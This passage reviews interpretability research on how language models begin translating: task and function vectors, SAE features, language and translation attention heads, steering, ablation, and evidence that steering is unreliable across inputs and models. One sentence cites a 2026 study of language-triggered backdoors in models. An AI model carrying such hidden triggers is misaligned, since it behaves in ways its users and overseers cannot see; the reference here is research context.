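Cleaning removed 50 to 80% of the active features across several models, including Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-3, and largely preserved the effect on the task. The cleaned vector often worked better than the original, which is not very surprising, since the cleaning procedure trains it to produce correct answers, while the original is only an average.

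### Execution and detection features

Among the features left after cleaning, Kharlapenko and colleagues identified *task-execution features*. In ordinary text, these are active just before the task is completed. The feature for opposites, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite of "hot" appears. In the example prompts, 89.8% of these features' total activation is on the arrows, which also come just before the answer.

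Tracing which other features matter for the task revealed *task-detection features*, which are active where an example of the task has just been completed, such as on "cold" in "hot → cold". In the example prompts, 96.8% of their activation falls on the answers, and none of it on the arrows. The strongest ones are in layer 11, one layer before the execution features.

(The two percentages partly reflect the method. Cleaning starts from features that are active at the arrows or at the answers, depending on where the task vector comes from, so it was always likely to find features concentrated there. The behaviour in ordinary text is better evidence, because those passages come from a general collection of web pages and not from the prompts that served to find the features.)

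The two kinds of feature suggest how a model might build a task vector. A detection feature activates at "hello" because a translation has just taken place. Attention heads copy this information to the next arrow, where it activates an execution feature, and the later layers produce a translation of the new word. This agrees with Todd and colleagues' finding that the heads that supply the function vector attend mostly to the answers in the examples.

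To test the connection, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the directions of the detection features while keeping the attention patterns fixed. The activation of the matching execution features fell substantially. The connection was unusually weak for two tasks: naming a person's profession and putting a verb into the "-ing" form. Removing the detection feature for one translation task also strongly weakened the execution features for the others.

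Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested whether each execution feature starts only its own task. They added one feature at a time to prompts without examples and measured how much more likely the correct answers became for each task. Most features helped a single task or a group of related tasks, such as the translations. The published chart makes the features look more specific than they are, because the researchers set small effects to zero and left out features that had little effect on any task. In the unfiltered results, many features have weak effects on several tasks.

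Subtracting the features had much less specific effects. With 32 examples in the prompt, subtracting a feature at every arrow often damaged unrelated tasks, and subtracting features unconnected to any particular task also did considerable harm. So the effect of adding an execution feature is fairly good evidence of what the feature does, but a failure after subtracting it is weak evidence, because suppressing a generally useful feature could also make translation worse.

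### The shared translation feature

Kharlapenko and colleagues report that their translation tasks share a general translation feature, which needs a separate feature for the language to specify the task completely. Their wording is confusing, because they say that the tasks translating *into* English share a feature for translating *from* English. Their appendix lists two separate execution features:

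- Feature 5579 is for translating into English. It is active in passages such as "joie de vivre (joy of life)", where an English explanation follows a foreign phrase.
- Feature 26987 is for translating from English into a foreign language. It is active where a foreign name follows an English one, as when an article on a Japanese game gives the original title of an item in brackets.

The need for a language feature makes most sense with the feature for translating out of English, because something else has to determine whether the model writes French, Spanish or Italian. A feature for translating into English already settles the target language. Two detection features are also split by direction, with 31123 for translations into English and 7928 for switches from English to another language.

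Like the features Wu and colleagues describe, these start a translation without containing the vocabulary of any one language. They are more convincing in one respect, because the texts that activate them are recognisably translations, whereas features 2291 and 3517 are active on most tokens of general text. But Kharlapenko and colleagues never asked the model to translate a sentence. They also found different features for the two directions of translation, which suggests that a feature found with English-to-Chinese prompts might not help with Chinese to English.

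### How much of the task the features account for

A few features can start a task, but that doesn't mean they are enough to carry it out. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured this with a score called *faithfulness*. They chose a set of nodes C, where a node is one feature at one kind of token (for instance, feature 5579 at the arrows), switched off all the others in the layers they studied, and computed

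faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's performance on the task, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with all its nodes switched off. A score of 1 means that the chosen nodes preserve the full model's performance, and 0 means that they do no better than ∅. It took about 500 nodes to reach an average score of 0.6. With the analysis limited to layers 11 and 12, where the detection and execution features are strongest, 10 to 60 nodes were enough.

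Even 500 nodes leave out 40% of the measured performance on tasks as easy as giving the French for "dog". The search also covered only layers 10 to 17, because Kharlapenko and colleagues' method for estimating each feature's importance was unreliable in the early layers. Part of the gap between a few features and 500 nodes must arise because the model has to find the right word as well as start the task. But the model also has backups for starting it. The researchers often saw several detection or execution features competing for the same task, and they had to remove several hundred nodes before performance collapsed.

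The nodes were largely specific to their tasks. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, other tasks mostly kept working. The main exceptions were closely related tasks, especially translation, where removing the nodes for one language pair damaged the others.

### Trained vectors, and vectors from instructions

Hendel et al. and Todd et al. extract their vectors from the model's own activity on a prompt. Researchers can also train a vector by adjusting it until it makes the model perform the task. Task vector cleaning starts from an extracted vector and then trains the activations. Training can give a stronger vector, but that vector is weaker evidence of how the model normally works, because it might exploit a direction that the model never uses on its own. Kharlapenko et al. guard against this by restricting the vector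 to SAE features and checking that the features are active on real examples of the task.

The choice of prompts raises a similar problem. Todd and colleagues find their heads by comparing correct examples with shuffled ones, so they could miss a head that behaves the same way on both. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead selects heads by how far their output on a task differs from a predicted average, which needs one run per prompt and no shuffled examples.

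Most people who want a translation write an instruction and give no examples. If an instruction produces a different vector than examples do, steering with a vector built from examples might be a poor substitute for the signal an instruction normally creates. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the function-vector recipe to prompts of any kind, so researchers can build one vector from examples and another from an instruction, and compare the attention heads that supply them.

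The masking experiments give some indirect evidence that instructions and examples are not interchangeable. GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored close to zero BLEU with an instruction and no examples, but could translate when given five examples, so the instruction alone evidently did not create a working signal in these base models. It still had an effect when examples were present. When Sia and colleagues hid only the examples and left the instruction visible, the models could do without the examples from an earlier layer. The visible instruction gave better translations in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 than in the base model when the examples were hidden from an early layer. Instructions and examples therefore seem to contribute to the same outcome, but how much each contributes depends on the model's training.

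The model family the vector comes from also matters. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) compared the two original recipes on newer models and concluded that they extract similar kinds of representation. In Gemma 3, however, its function vectors failed to start tasks without examples. Nguyen and colleagues later found a feature in the same family that improves translation when doubled, but their prompts contained an instruction to translate, whereas a function vector added to a bare input has to supply the whole signal.

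## The case for two separate signals, target language and meaning

Lasnier and colleagues at the French research institute Inria got Gemma 3 models to translate a bare sentence, without examples or instructions, by supplying two kinds of signal. One sets the language of the output, and the other makes the output mean the same as the source. In their account, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, translation requires both signals, which are carried by separate groups of attention heads called language heads and translation heads. A model with only the first signal would write, for example, French that might have nothing to do with the source sentence, while a model with only the second would translate into an unpredictable language.

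They looked for these heads in base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama families. They tested translation in both directions between English and ten other languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Wolof. The most detailed results come from Gemma-3-12B.

### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

Lasnier and colleagues compare each clean prompt with two corrupted ones, each of which removes one of the signals. Here is an invented English-to-French case, with two examples instead of the usual five:

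| Source sentence | Clean prompt | Mixed-language prompt | Random-sentence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sea is calm. | La mer est calme. | El mar está en calma. | Il a perdu ses clés. |
| She bought some bread. | Elle a acheté du pain. | Она купила хлеб. | Le train part à midi. |
| The cat is asleep. | (to be translated) | (to be translated) | (to be translated) |

Each source sentence follows "Q:" and each answer follows "A:", and no language or task is named in any of the prompts. In the mixed-language prompt, both answers are correct translations, but nothing indicates that the next one should be in French. In the random-sentence prompt, both answers are in French (meaning "He lost his keys" and "The train leaves at noon"), but neither translates its source. Restoring a head's normal output on the mixed-language prompt shows whether the head carries the target language. Restoring it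 on the random-sentence prompt shows whether the head carries the signal that the answer should mean the same as the source.

### Choosing where to patch

When the answer is a single word, researchers can measure the effect of a patch on that word. "Le chat dort" has several tokens, and the effect of a corruption may show at one of them and not at the next. To choose a token, Lasnier and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

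KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t))

P is the model's prediction for the next token after the clean prompt, and Q is its prediction after the corrupted one. They calculate the divergence between P and Q for every token of the reference translation, giving the model the correct preceding tokens each time, and then patch where the divergence is largest.

Suppose the clean prompt gives "Le" a probability of 60% as the first token, and the random-sentence prompt gives it 40%, since many French sentences begin with "Le". If we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence is

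0.6·log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.08

After "Le", the clean prompt might give "chat" 90% and the random-sentence prompt only 10%, because it gives no reason to mention a cat. The divergence is now about 1.76, so the patch should go at the second token. With the mixed-language prompt, the patch would probably go at the first token. Before that token, the model might continue in Spanish or Russian, but once it has written "Le", both prompts lead to "chat".

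For the random-sentence prompt, they therefore patch in each head's average output from clean prompts after "Le". The score Δ measures the effect on "chat". Splitting 997 sentences into groups of six gives about 166 clean prompts for each direction.

An average over 166 different sentences contains almost nothing about the subject of any one of them, such as cats. A head can therefore score well only if it carries something that all the clean prompts share, such as the target language or the request for a translation. A head that copies the words of the source sentence will score close to zero, even if the model can't translate without it.

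The first token is usually a good enough choice, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the start of a reply largely determines whether the model translates. In Gemma-3-4B, patching at the first token identified the same top two language heads as the KL method, and largely the same translation heads. Steering Gemma-3-12B worked about equally well whichever token was used, although smaller models were more sensitive to the choice.

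### A few heads of each kind

In Gemma-3-12B, only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, stand out, and they are largely the same in all 20 directions. A single example in the prompt is enough to identify them.

To check whether the two groups are separate, Lasnier and colleagues took the top 5% of heads on each test and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. The index was 0.13 for Gemma-3-12B and usually below 0.2 for the other models. For two groups of equal size, an index of 0.13 means that they share about 23% of their members, compared with about 5% if the groups were chosen at random. Most of these heads therefore belong to only one group, but some probably carry both signals.

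The pattern is weaker for languages that a model handles poorly and in the smallest models. Hardly any head stands out when Qwen3 models translate into Swahili, which they struggle to write. For Wolof, the scores in Gemma-3-12B are positive but smaller. In the smallest models, many heads have negative scores on the random-sentence test, meaning that the patch made the correct token less likely. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that these models have trouble distinguishing real translations from random sentences in the same language.

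Projecting a head's average output onto the model's vocabulary shows which tokens it promotes. In the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the top language head for English to French promotes "French", "Quebec" and "à". For Portuguese, the list includes "Brazilian" and "São". The top translation head promotes a mixture of fragments from many languages, and its list is much the same for every translation direction. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that language heads specify the target language in models of every size from one billion parameters up. One exception in their own lists is the language head for English to Swahili in Gemma-3-12B, which mostly promotes Indonesian, Japanese and Polish words.

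### Steering both kinds of head

To test whether these heads are enough to start a translation, Lasnier and colleagues built a steering vector for each one from its average output on clean prompts. These vectors resemble function vectors, except that they stay separate and each is added to the residual stream at its own head's layer. Lasnier and colleagues added them at every token the model generated. They tested the method with the instruction-free prompt on 1,012 sentences not used to find the heads.

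Steering 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads made Gemma-3-12B translate as well as it did with an instruction, or better. When translating from English, the steered model averaged 34.9 BLEU and 4.7 on MetricX, where lower is better. With five examples in the prompt and no steering, the same model scored 37.51 and 4.06. Lasnier and colleagues report a gap of only 2.6 BLEU and 0.6 MetricX points. According to their table's caption, however, the five-example scores are averages over all directions, including those into English, which tend to score higher. The gap for translation from English alone may therefore be even smaller.

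The instruction is a fairly weak baseline, though, because these are base models. Steering looks best by this comparison in the smallest Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, where it scored far better than instruction. But even with five examples, that model reaches only 12.15 BLEU, with a MetricX error of 13.55. The models with one and four billion parameters came close to their instructed scores when steered, particularly when translating into English.

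Steering only one kind of head gave much worse scores, especially out of English. Lasnier and colleagues give five examples of what goes wrong in English-to-French translation:

- With only the translation heads steered, Gemma-3-12B translated all five sentences, but two came out in Chinese and one in Spanish.
- With only the language heads steered, the output was always French. For two of the sentences, however, it was the single word "Vrai" ("True"), as if the sentence had been a quiz question.

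In the other three cases, steering the language heads alone produced a proper French translation. This doesn't fit well with the claim that each kind of head has a separate job. One explanation is that the language vectors come from prompts full of translations, so they may also carry some of the signal to preserve meaning. Another is that a translation is a natural continuation anyway when an English sentence is followed by an answer that has to be in French. We can't estimate how often this happens from five chosen examples, but they suggest the language signal is sometimes enough to start a translation.

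These results probably differ from those of Wu and colleagues, who improved translation by doubling a single feature, because the prompts were different. Wu and colleagues' prompts asked for Chinese by name, so the language signal was presumably already there and only the signal to translate needed strengthening. A bare sentence provides neither signal. The two-signal account also fits the general translation feature that Kharlapenko and colleagues found, which needs a separate feature for the language.

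The strength of the steering matters too. Lasnier and colleagues mostly used an amplification factor α of 1, which adds each head's average output without scaling it. In tests on three models translating from English into French and Swahili, factors between 0.5 and 3 worked best. Steering fewer heads required a larger factor. Very large factors broke the model's output, and negative ones, which subtract the average outputs, were extremely disruptive.

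### Removing each kind of head

Lasnier and colleagues also used ablation to test whether the model can translate without these heads. This time the prompt contained an instruction, such as "Translate from English to French". They ablated the top language heads, the top translation heads or both, and compared the results with ablating the same number of random heads. Ablating as few as 1% of the identified heads substantially damaged translation, while ablating random heads did not have the same effect.

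Which heads matter more depends on the direction of translation. When Gemma-3-12B translated from English, removing 1% of its language heads left it unable to keep to the target language, and its scores collapsed. Removing translation heads lowered the scores more gradually. When it translated into English, removing translation heads made the scores collapse, while removing language heads lowered them more slowly. The output stayed in English in both cases.

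Lasnier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to training data that is mostly English. A model that writes English by default needs a signal mainly when it has to write another language. This would also explain why the language heads had lower patching scores when English was the target.

The averages don't show how varied the outputs are. Without language heads, one French translation of a sentence about carbon dioxide emissions begins in French, gives "carbon dioxide" in Spanish and finishes in English. In another case, instead of translating a text about the purpose of science and the scientific method, the model writes a short explanation in English of what the scientific method is. The task-initiation idea is meant to explain failures like this, and here the failure results from removing language heads.

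When Lasnier and colleagues summarise the results for a general audience, they describe the output without translation heads as fluent but inaccurate. The full results are more mixed, with many repetitions of the source text as well as poor translations. A model that repeats the source has failed to start the task, whereas one that translates badly has started it. The translation heads therefore seem to affect both whether the model translates and how well it does so, and there are no separate counts of the two failures to show which effect is larger. (One of the published examples of this ablation shows no damage at all. The French output is identical to the reference translation, word for word, so Gemma may have seen that test sentence during training.)

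Ablation also provides evidence on whether instructions and examples create the same signal, which the task-vector studies left open. Lasnier and colleagues found the heads using prompts with examples and no instruction, but removing those heads also disrupted translation from an instruction. So both kinds of prompt must depend on some of the same heads, even if they also use others.

### Earlier work on wrong-language output

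Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, had already tried to use attention heads to stop Llama 2 7B from writing in the wrong language and from repeating a phrase until the output ends. Their prompts named the source language, gave the sentence, and then named the target language. Even so, 45% of the outputs were in the wrong language when the target was German and 33% when it was Chinese. Wrong-language outputs became rare when the prompt included a single example.

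Wang and colleagues built a function vector using Todd and colleagues' method, with prompts containing ten translated sentences and, for comparison, prompts with the translations shuffled. They kept the 32 of 1,024 attention heads with the largest effect. For Chinese to English, adding this vector at layer 11 reduced wrong-language output by 73%, from 4.9% to about 1.3%, but also lowered BLEU by 37%, from 17.1 to about 10.7. In a separate test with one example in the prompt, it made repetition almost six times as common.

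They suspected that some of the 32 heads had nothing to do with the fault, so they searched in four directions separately and kept only the heads found in all four. They also spread the vector over those heads instead of adding it all in one place. The table shows the results of this refined version, calculated from the percentage changes that Wang and colleagues report. The last column gives the unmodified model's BLEU on outputs with neither fault.

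| Direction | Wrong language, before → after | BLEU, before → after | BLEU without faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 45.2% → 6.3% | 12.6 → 22.3 | 21.9 |
| English to Chinese | 32.7% → 9.8% | 16.3 → 20.4 | 25.3 |
| German to English | 2.2% → 1.5% | 35.3 → 35.2 | 35.7 |
| Chinese to English | 4.9% → 2.2% | 17.1 → 14.7 | 17.6 |

Lasnier and colleagues say that these vectors reduced wrong-language output without improving translation quality. That is true of the first version for Chinese to English and of the refined version for translation into English, but the refined vectors raised BLEU considerably for translation out of English. For German, the score rose only to about the level of the outputs that had been free of faults all along. The vectors evidently made the model produce German translations it was already capable of, and there is no sign that they improved those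 translations. For Chinese, the score stayed well below that level even though about 90% of the outputs were in the right language, so the steering probably made some translations worse.

It is surprising that heads found this way correct the language, because the shuffled prompts contain the target language throughout. This may be because "wrong language" also covers outputs where the model never started translating and continued in English, which a signal to translate would correct.

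### Word translation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, studied the translation of single words. The prompts described in the preprint give an English word such as "cloud", followed by the Chinese name for the Chinese language, a colon and an opening quotation mark. They usually corrupted the prompt by replacing the name of the target language, for instance with "Nothing". In some versions they changed the task instead, asking how to eat a word rather than how to say it. They patched in the opposite direction from Lasnier and colleagues. They ran the intact prompt, replaced one head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt, and measured how far the score of the correct word fell.

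In Llama 2 7B, fewer than 5% of the heads changed that score by more than 1%, most of them in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Disabling these heads one after another greatly reduced the accuracy of English-to-Chinese translation, while disabling random heads changed it by no more than 2%. Zhang and colleagues sorted the important heads by the tokens they attend to. Source heads attend to the word to be translated, indicator heads to the language names and punctuation that mark the prompt as a translation, and positional heads to neighbouring tokens.

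To test whether these heads matter for whole sentences, they fine-tuned only the selected heads on translations. English-to-German BLEU rose from 13.0 to 27.6, about the same as the 27.9 they got by training every parameter. But training an equal number of randomly chosen components raised it to 22.7, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on finding the important heads.

The preprint also reports that fine-tuning on translations hardly changed which heads were important, although further training on general text changed this a good deal. Lasnier and colleagues studied only base models, and the fine-tuning result gives some reason to expect similar heads in fine-tuned models. However, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on translations, not on the general requests used to turn a base model into an assistant.

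### The heads the studies share

Both earlier studies used Llama 2 7B, so Lasnier and colleagues ran their own search on that model for English-to-Chinese translation and compared the results. Four of the five most important heads in the word-translation study were language heads, and the eighth most important was the third-strongest translation head. Three of the top five heads that Wang and colleagues found were among the top five translation heads.

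The corrupted prompts explain this difference well. Zhang and colleagues mostly removed the name of the target language and mostly found language heads. Wang and colleagues kept the target language but broke the link between each sentence and its translation, much as the random-sentence prompt does, and found translation heads. Each group therefore seems to have found mainly one of the two signals. Neither group was looking for the distinction, so this is good evidence that it is real. Supplying both signals may also help explain why Lasnier and colleagues got better results from steering, though they also used newer models and put each head's vector back at its own layer.

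The most important head in the word-translation study, head 8 of layer 31, scores close to zero in the newer search by Lasnier and colleagues. Layer 31 is the model's last, so this head may help to write the particular Chinese word. Their method would miss such a head because it patches in an average over many sentences. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another group of heads, which match words in the source with words in the translation. Lasnier and colleagues did not find these among their own heads in a Qwen3 model, which they attribute to the different aims of the two searches. Matching words is also specific to each sentence, so the averaging would hide it too. Both cases suggest that their search finds heads that signal the translation task and the target language, but misses many of the heads that do the translating.

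Language heads may not be specific to translation either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), ran a similar patching test on ordinary text that involved no translation, comparing a context in French, German, Italian or Spanish with one in English. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, many of the same heads carried the output language for all four languages. If the language heads in Gemma 3 are of this kind, they help the model write in any language other than English, and only the translation heads might carry a signal specific to translation.

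## The case against reliable control across inputs and models

Each of the three accounts rests mainly on average scores from a handful of models. Even if all of those results are correct, steering could still be unreliable. It may make some sentences worse even when the average score is good, and it may do nothing in many other models.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested both original recipes for task vectors much more widely, on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Three of the tasks were giving the opposite of a word, the past tense of a verb and the capital of a country. The other eight were translating single words between English and French, Spanish, German or Italian, in both directions, so the study is largely a test of translation.

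### Two recipes on 36 models

Both recipes intervene at a single layer, where Hendel and colleagues overwrite the residual stream with their task vector and Todd and colleagues add their function vector to it. For every combination of model and task, Da Silva and colleagues then computed

recovery = accuracy with the vector and no examples ÷ accuracy with five examples

Recovery is the accuracy with the vector divided by the accuracy with five examples, so a model's poor vocabulary doesn't count against the vector. A model that gets 80% of the words right with five examples and 60% with the vector has a recovery of 75%. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that reached each level of recovery.

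| Method | 50% recovery | 75% recovery | 90% recovery | 100% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search over settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

All three rows already use the best layer for each combination. The search also covers eight numbers of heads, from 2 to 1,024, and eight multipliers for the vector, from 0.5 to 64. In a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, that makes 2,048 settings, and the recovery score is the best result among them on 50 test words, so some of the improvement from 20% to 52% is probably luck. Building a vector and finding its best settings also took more than two hours of processor time per task on a smaller model, and six and a half hours on a larger one.

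A recovery of 90% is a demanding standard that none of Hendel and colleagues' four translation results in the earlier table would meet. The best, English to French in LLaMA 13B, is 83%, and the worst is 47%. So the low figures partly reflect how modest the original translation results were. The 50% column is better evidence for the sceptics. Even after the search, function vectors failed to recover half of the five-example accuracy in 24% of combinations, and task vectors failed in 31%.

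It is also hard to predict where a vector will work. When naming capitals, GPT-J came close to its best score with a function vector built from only two of its 448 heads. In a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for the same task had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total. Todd and colleagues had found that the same few heads served every task in GPT-J, but in Llama 3.1 8B different heads mattered for different tasks. The best layer also varied widely. Instruction tuning and similar later training tended to help function vectors and weaken task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' designs, including number of layers and vocabulary size, and found no pattern that explained the differences.

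Model size doesn't reliably predict how well steering works. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested that had at least 13 billion parameters. But *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that a different kind of vector, which pushes a model towards processing a question as if it were in English, helped smaller models more. The paper suggests that larger models had little left to gain, or that adding a fixed vector suits their internal representations less well.

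The one regularity among function vectors was that those for translating out of English worked poorly in many models. In this direction, vectors built from 2, 16 or 32 attention heads did worse than those built from 64 or 128, whereas a few heads were usually enough for translating into English.

### What steering head by head can answer

These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Lasnier and colleagues, who made Gemma-3-12B translate bare sentences out of English by steering about 1% of its heads of each kind. But the two groups used different methods. Da Silva and colleagues sum the heads' outputs into one vector, add it at one layer, and check only the next token. Lasnier and colleagues add each head's output at that head's own layer, repeat this for every token the model generates, and score whole sentences.

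Adding the language heads' combined contributions at one layer could well do damage. In Gemma-3-4B, the two strongest language heads are in layers 17 and 24. If the summed vector is added at layer 12, the layer-24 head's contribution passes through a dozen layers that don't normally receive it, and those layers may distort it or respond to it unhelpfully.

The two-signal account also suggests why translating out of English takes so many heads. Da Silva and colleagues, like Todd and colleagues, rank heads by comparing correct examples with shuffled ones, a test that can easily miss the language heads. A vector would then pick them up only by including heads from far down the list. Translation into English depends less on language heads, so it would suffer less. (This is a conjecture, since Da Silva and colleagues didn't sort their heads into the two kinds.)

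Steering at every token explains less than one might expect. It can keep a model in French through a long sentence, but Da Silva and colleagues scored only the first token after the prompt, and by then repeated steering has intervened no more often than steering once. Scoring whole sentences, however, gives credit for partial success, because a translation can start badly and still earn a fair BLEU score.

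Other failures do not come from summing heads. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, so it already contains the output of every head up to that point, each added at its own layer. Yet task vectors reached 90% recovery in only 35% of combinations. A flaw in the recipe alone also cannot explain why it works in GPT-J but fails on many tasks in Qwen2 7B.

Results on Gemma 3 give some evidence that the steering method matters. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* found that function vectors failed to start tasks in this family without examples, and head-by-head steering later worked there, though on different tasks. Lasnier and colleagues tested only 11 models, all base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They did not test Mistral, OLMo or Falcon models, which Da Silva and colleagues included, though the models in that study date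 from around the end of 2024 or earlier. Both groups used Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, so a direct comparison would be easy to run, but neither tried the other's method. For now, head-by-head steering looks like a better way to start a translation, but it has been tested on a much narrower range of models.

### Inputs that respond the wrong way

Even in a model where steering works on average, it may fail on particular inputs. The first systematic evidence of this came from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They studied 40 datasets of questions about matters such as a model's personality and goals, each with two possible answers, one of which shows the trait under study. For each dataset they built a steering vector

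v = average of (activity at the answer that shows the trait − activity at the other answer)

and added λv to the residual stream for seven values of λ between −1.5 and 1.5. For each question they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer with the trait, and fitted a straight line to show how this preference changed with λ. The slope of the line is the question's *steerability*. Suppose that as λ goes from −1 to 0 to 1, the preference goes from 0 to 1 to 2 on one question, and from 2 to 1 to 0 on another. The slopes are 1 and −1. The average is zero, although the vector had a strong effect on both questions.

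The slopes varied widely in every dataset, and every dataset had some questions with negative slopes. In several datasets, steering shifted the answers to almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. The format of the questions was part of the reason. In some datasets, steering worked better when the answer with the trait was "A", and in others when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the positions when they built the vectors. The vectors evidently contained something besides the trait.

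They also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes, for example when an added instruction encourages or discourages the trait. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with the new ones, but less well on average. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This would be a problem for translation, because people most need steering on prompts where the model behaves differently and doesn't translate.

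Tan and colleagues tested only two models, a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5, and found that mostly the same datasets were easy to steer in both. They conclude that steerability depends more on the behaviour than on the model. Da Silva and colleagues, however, tested 36 models and found large differences between them on the same task. The two studies used different kinds of vectors, and the larger sample is a much better test of variation between models.

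It isn't clear how far the findings about individual questions apply to translation, because choosing between two short answers is very different from writing a sentence. But they do show why an average isn't enough to judge steering. When Wu and colleagues doubled feature 2291, the number of unfaithful outputs fell by about 78 in 900. The change may have repaired 78 translations and spoiled none, or repaired 120 and spoiled 42. Anyone who wanted to use the feature in a translation service would need to know which of these happened.

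### Predicting the failures

If researchers could tell beforehand which vectors will fail, unreliable steering would be less of a problem. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that appeared as a preprint in 2026, looked for warning signs in the geometry of the training data. Braun tested 36 datasets of the same two-answer kind on Llama 2 7B Chat and found two predictors:

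- *Directional agreement.* Each training example has its own difference between the two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering is more reliable when the individual differences point in nearly the same direction as the average.
- *Separability.* Steering is also more reliable when the activity for the two kinds of answer forms well-separated groups along the direction of the vector.

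Both make sense if a steering vector works only when a single direction in the model's activity can represent the behaviour. Braun concludes that unreliable behaviours don't fit a single direction. The evidence for this is a correlation, though. Also, seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so no one direction is uniquely right.

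Wu and colleagues found their features with a consistency filter that relies on a similar idea. But in the replication by Nguyen and colleagues, nearly all the features that passed such a filter had little effect when doubled. At least for translation features, agreement alone is a poor predictor of what steering will do.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a simpler check, which applies the model's output step directly to the steering direction and measures how strongly the direction promotes the desired token. Across five models, the correlation between this measure and how easily a concept could be steered was between 0.86 and 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But the check may be unsuitable for task-initiation features, since neither Todd and colleagues' English-to-French vector nor Wu and colleagues' two strongest features clearly promote the expected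 tokens. A feature that works through later layers could fail the check and still be useful.

Another option is to detect failure as it happens. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a model's internal activity during the first few tokens of a steered reply to predict whether the steering will succeed. Its training and test data come from 1.4 million steered replies covering 150 concepts. On concepts it wasn't trained on, it scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. That is enough to greatly reduce the computation needed to find a suitable steering strength, but many of its predictions are still wrong.

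### Three meanings of "carries over"

Claims that a signal carries over from one model to another can mean three different things:

- *The recipe works again.* Researchers repeat the whole search on the new model and find a signal that starts the task there.
- *The same component exists.* Both models have a feature or head that does the same job.
- *The signal itself can be moved.* A vector taken from one model starts the task when researchers insert it into another.

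Da Silva and colleagues tested whether the search method works again, as did Nguyen and colleagues when they repeated their search on Gemma 3. The method can fail because it overlooked a component that is present, and its success doesn't prove that the signal can be moved from one model to another. Gemma-2-2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2-9B with 3,584, so a vector from one doesn't fit into the other without conversion.

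Wu and colleagues claim that the mechanism for starting a translation transfers well between models of the same family, but not between families. Their experiment instead tests whether one model's translation features can be used to choose training data for other models. From a pool of 100,000 English-Chinese sentence pairs, they picked 50,000 with high translation quality and low activation of Gemma-2-2B-IT's translation features, on the theory that the model has trouble recognising these as translation tasks. They then fine-tuned two larger models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B, on this selection and compared the results with those of other ways of choosing 50,000 pairs.

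| Training data | Gemma-2-9B-IT: COMET | Gemma-2-9B-IT: hallucination rate | Llama-3.1-8B: COMET | Llama-3.1-8B: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.50 | 12.50% | 80.60 | 10.00% |
| Random pairs | 85.36 | 4.21% | 86.20 | 0.20% |
| Best translations | 84.17 | 4.97% | 86.69 | 0.10% |
| Chosen with the features | 86.48 | 0.60% | 86.34 | 0.30% |

The features helped in the Gemma model, where unfaithful outputs fell from 4.21% to 0.60% of 900 test sentences, or from about 38 to about 5. But the large model received only a set of sentence pairs, and no feature, vector or head from the small model. The result shows that sentences on which the small model's features are weak make good training data for the larger model. This could be because both models have the same translation feature, but it could also be because these sentences are difficult for many models,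 for instance because they look like chat messages.

The Llama result is also weak evidence that the mechanism fails to carry over. Random data had already cut that model's hallucination rate to 0.20%, or about two sentences in 900, which left the features almost no room to lower it further. The difference between 0.20% and 0.30% is about one sentence. On COMET, feature-based selection scored slightly higher than random data but lower than taking the best translations.

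A fairer test of the difference between families would use a Llama model that still made many mistakes after training on random data. It would also use features from a small Llama to choose data for the large Gemma, to see whether the family matters. To test the claim about shared mechanisms, Wu and colleagues could have doubled the large Gemma model's own features. They had already searched that model for candidates but report no steering results for it.

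### Whether two SAEs find the same features

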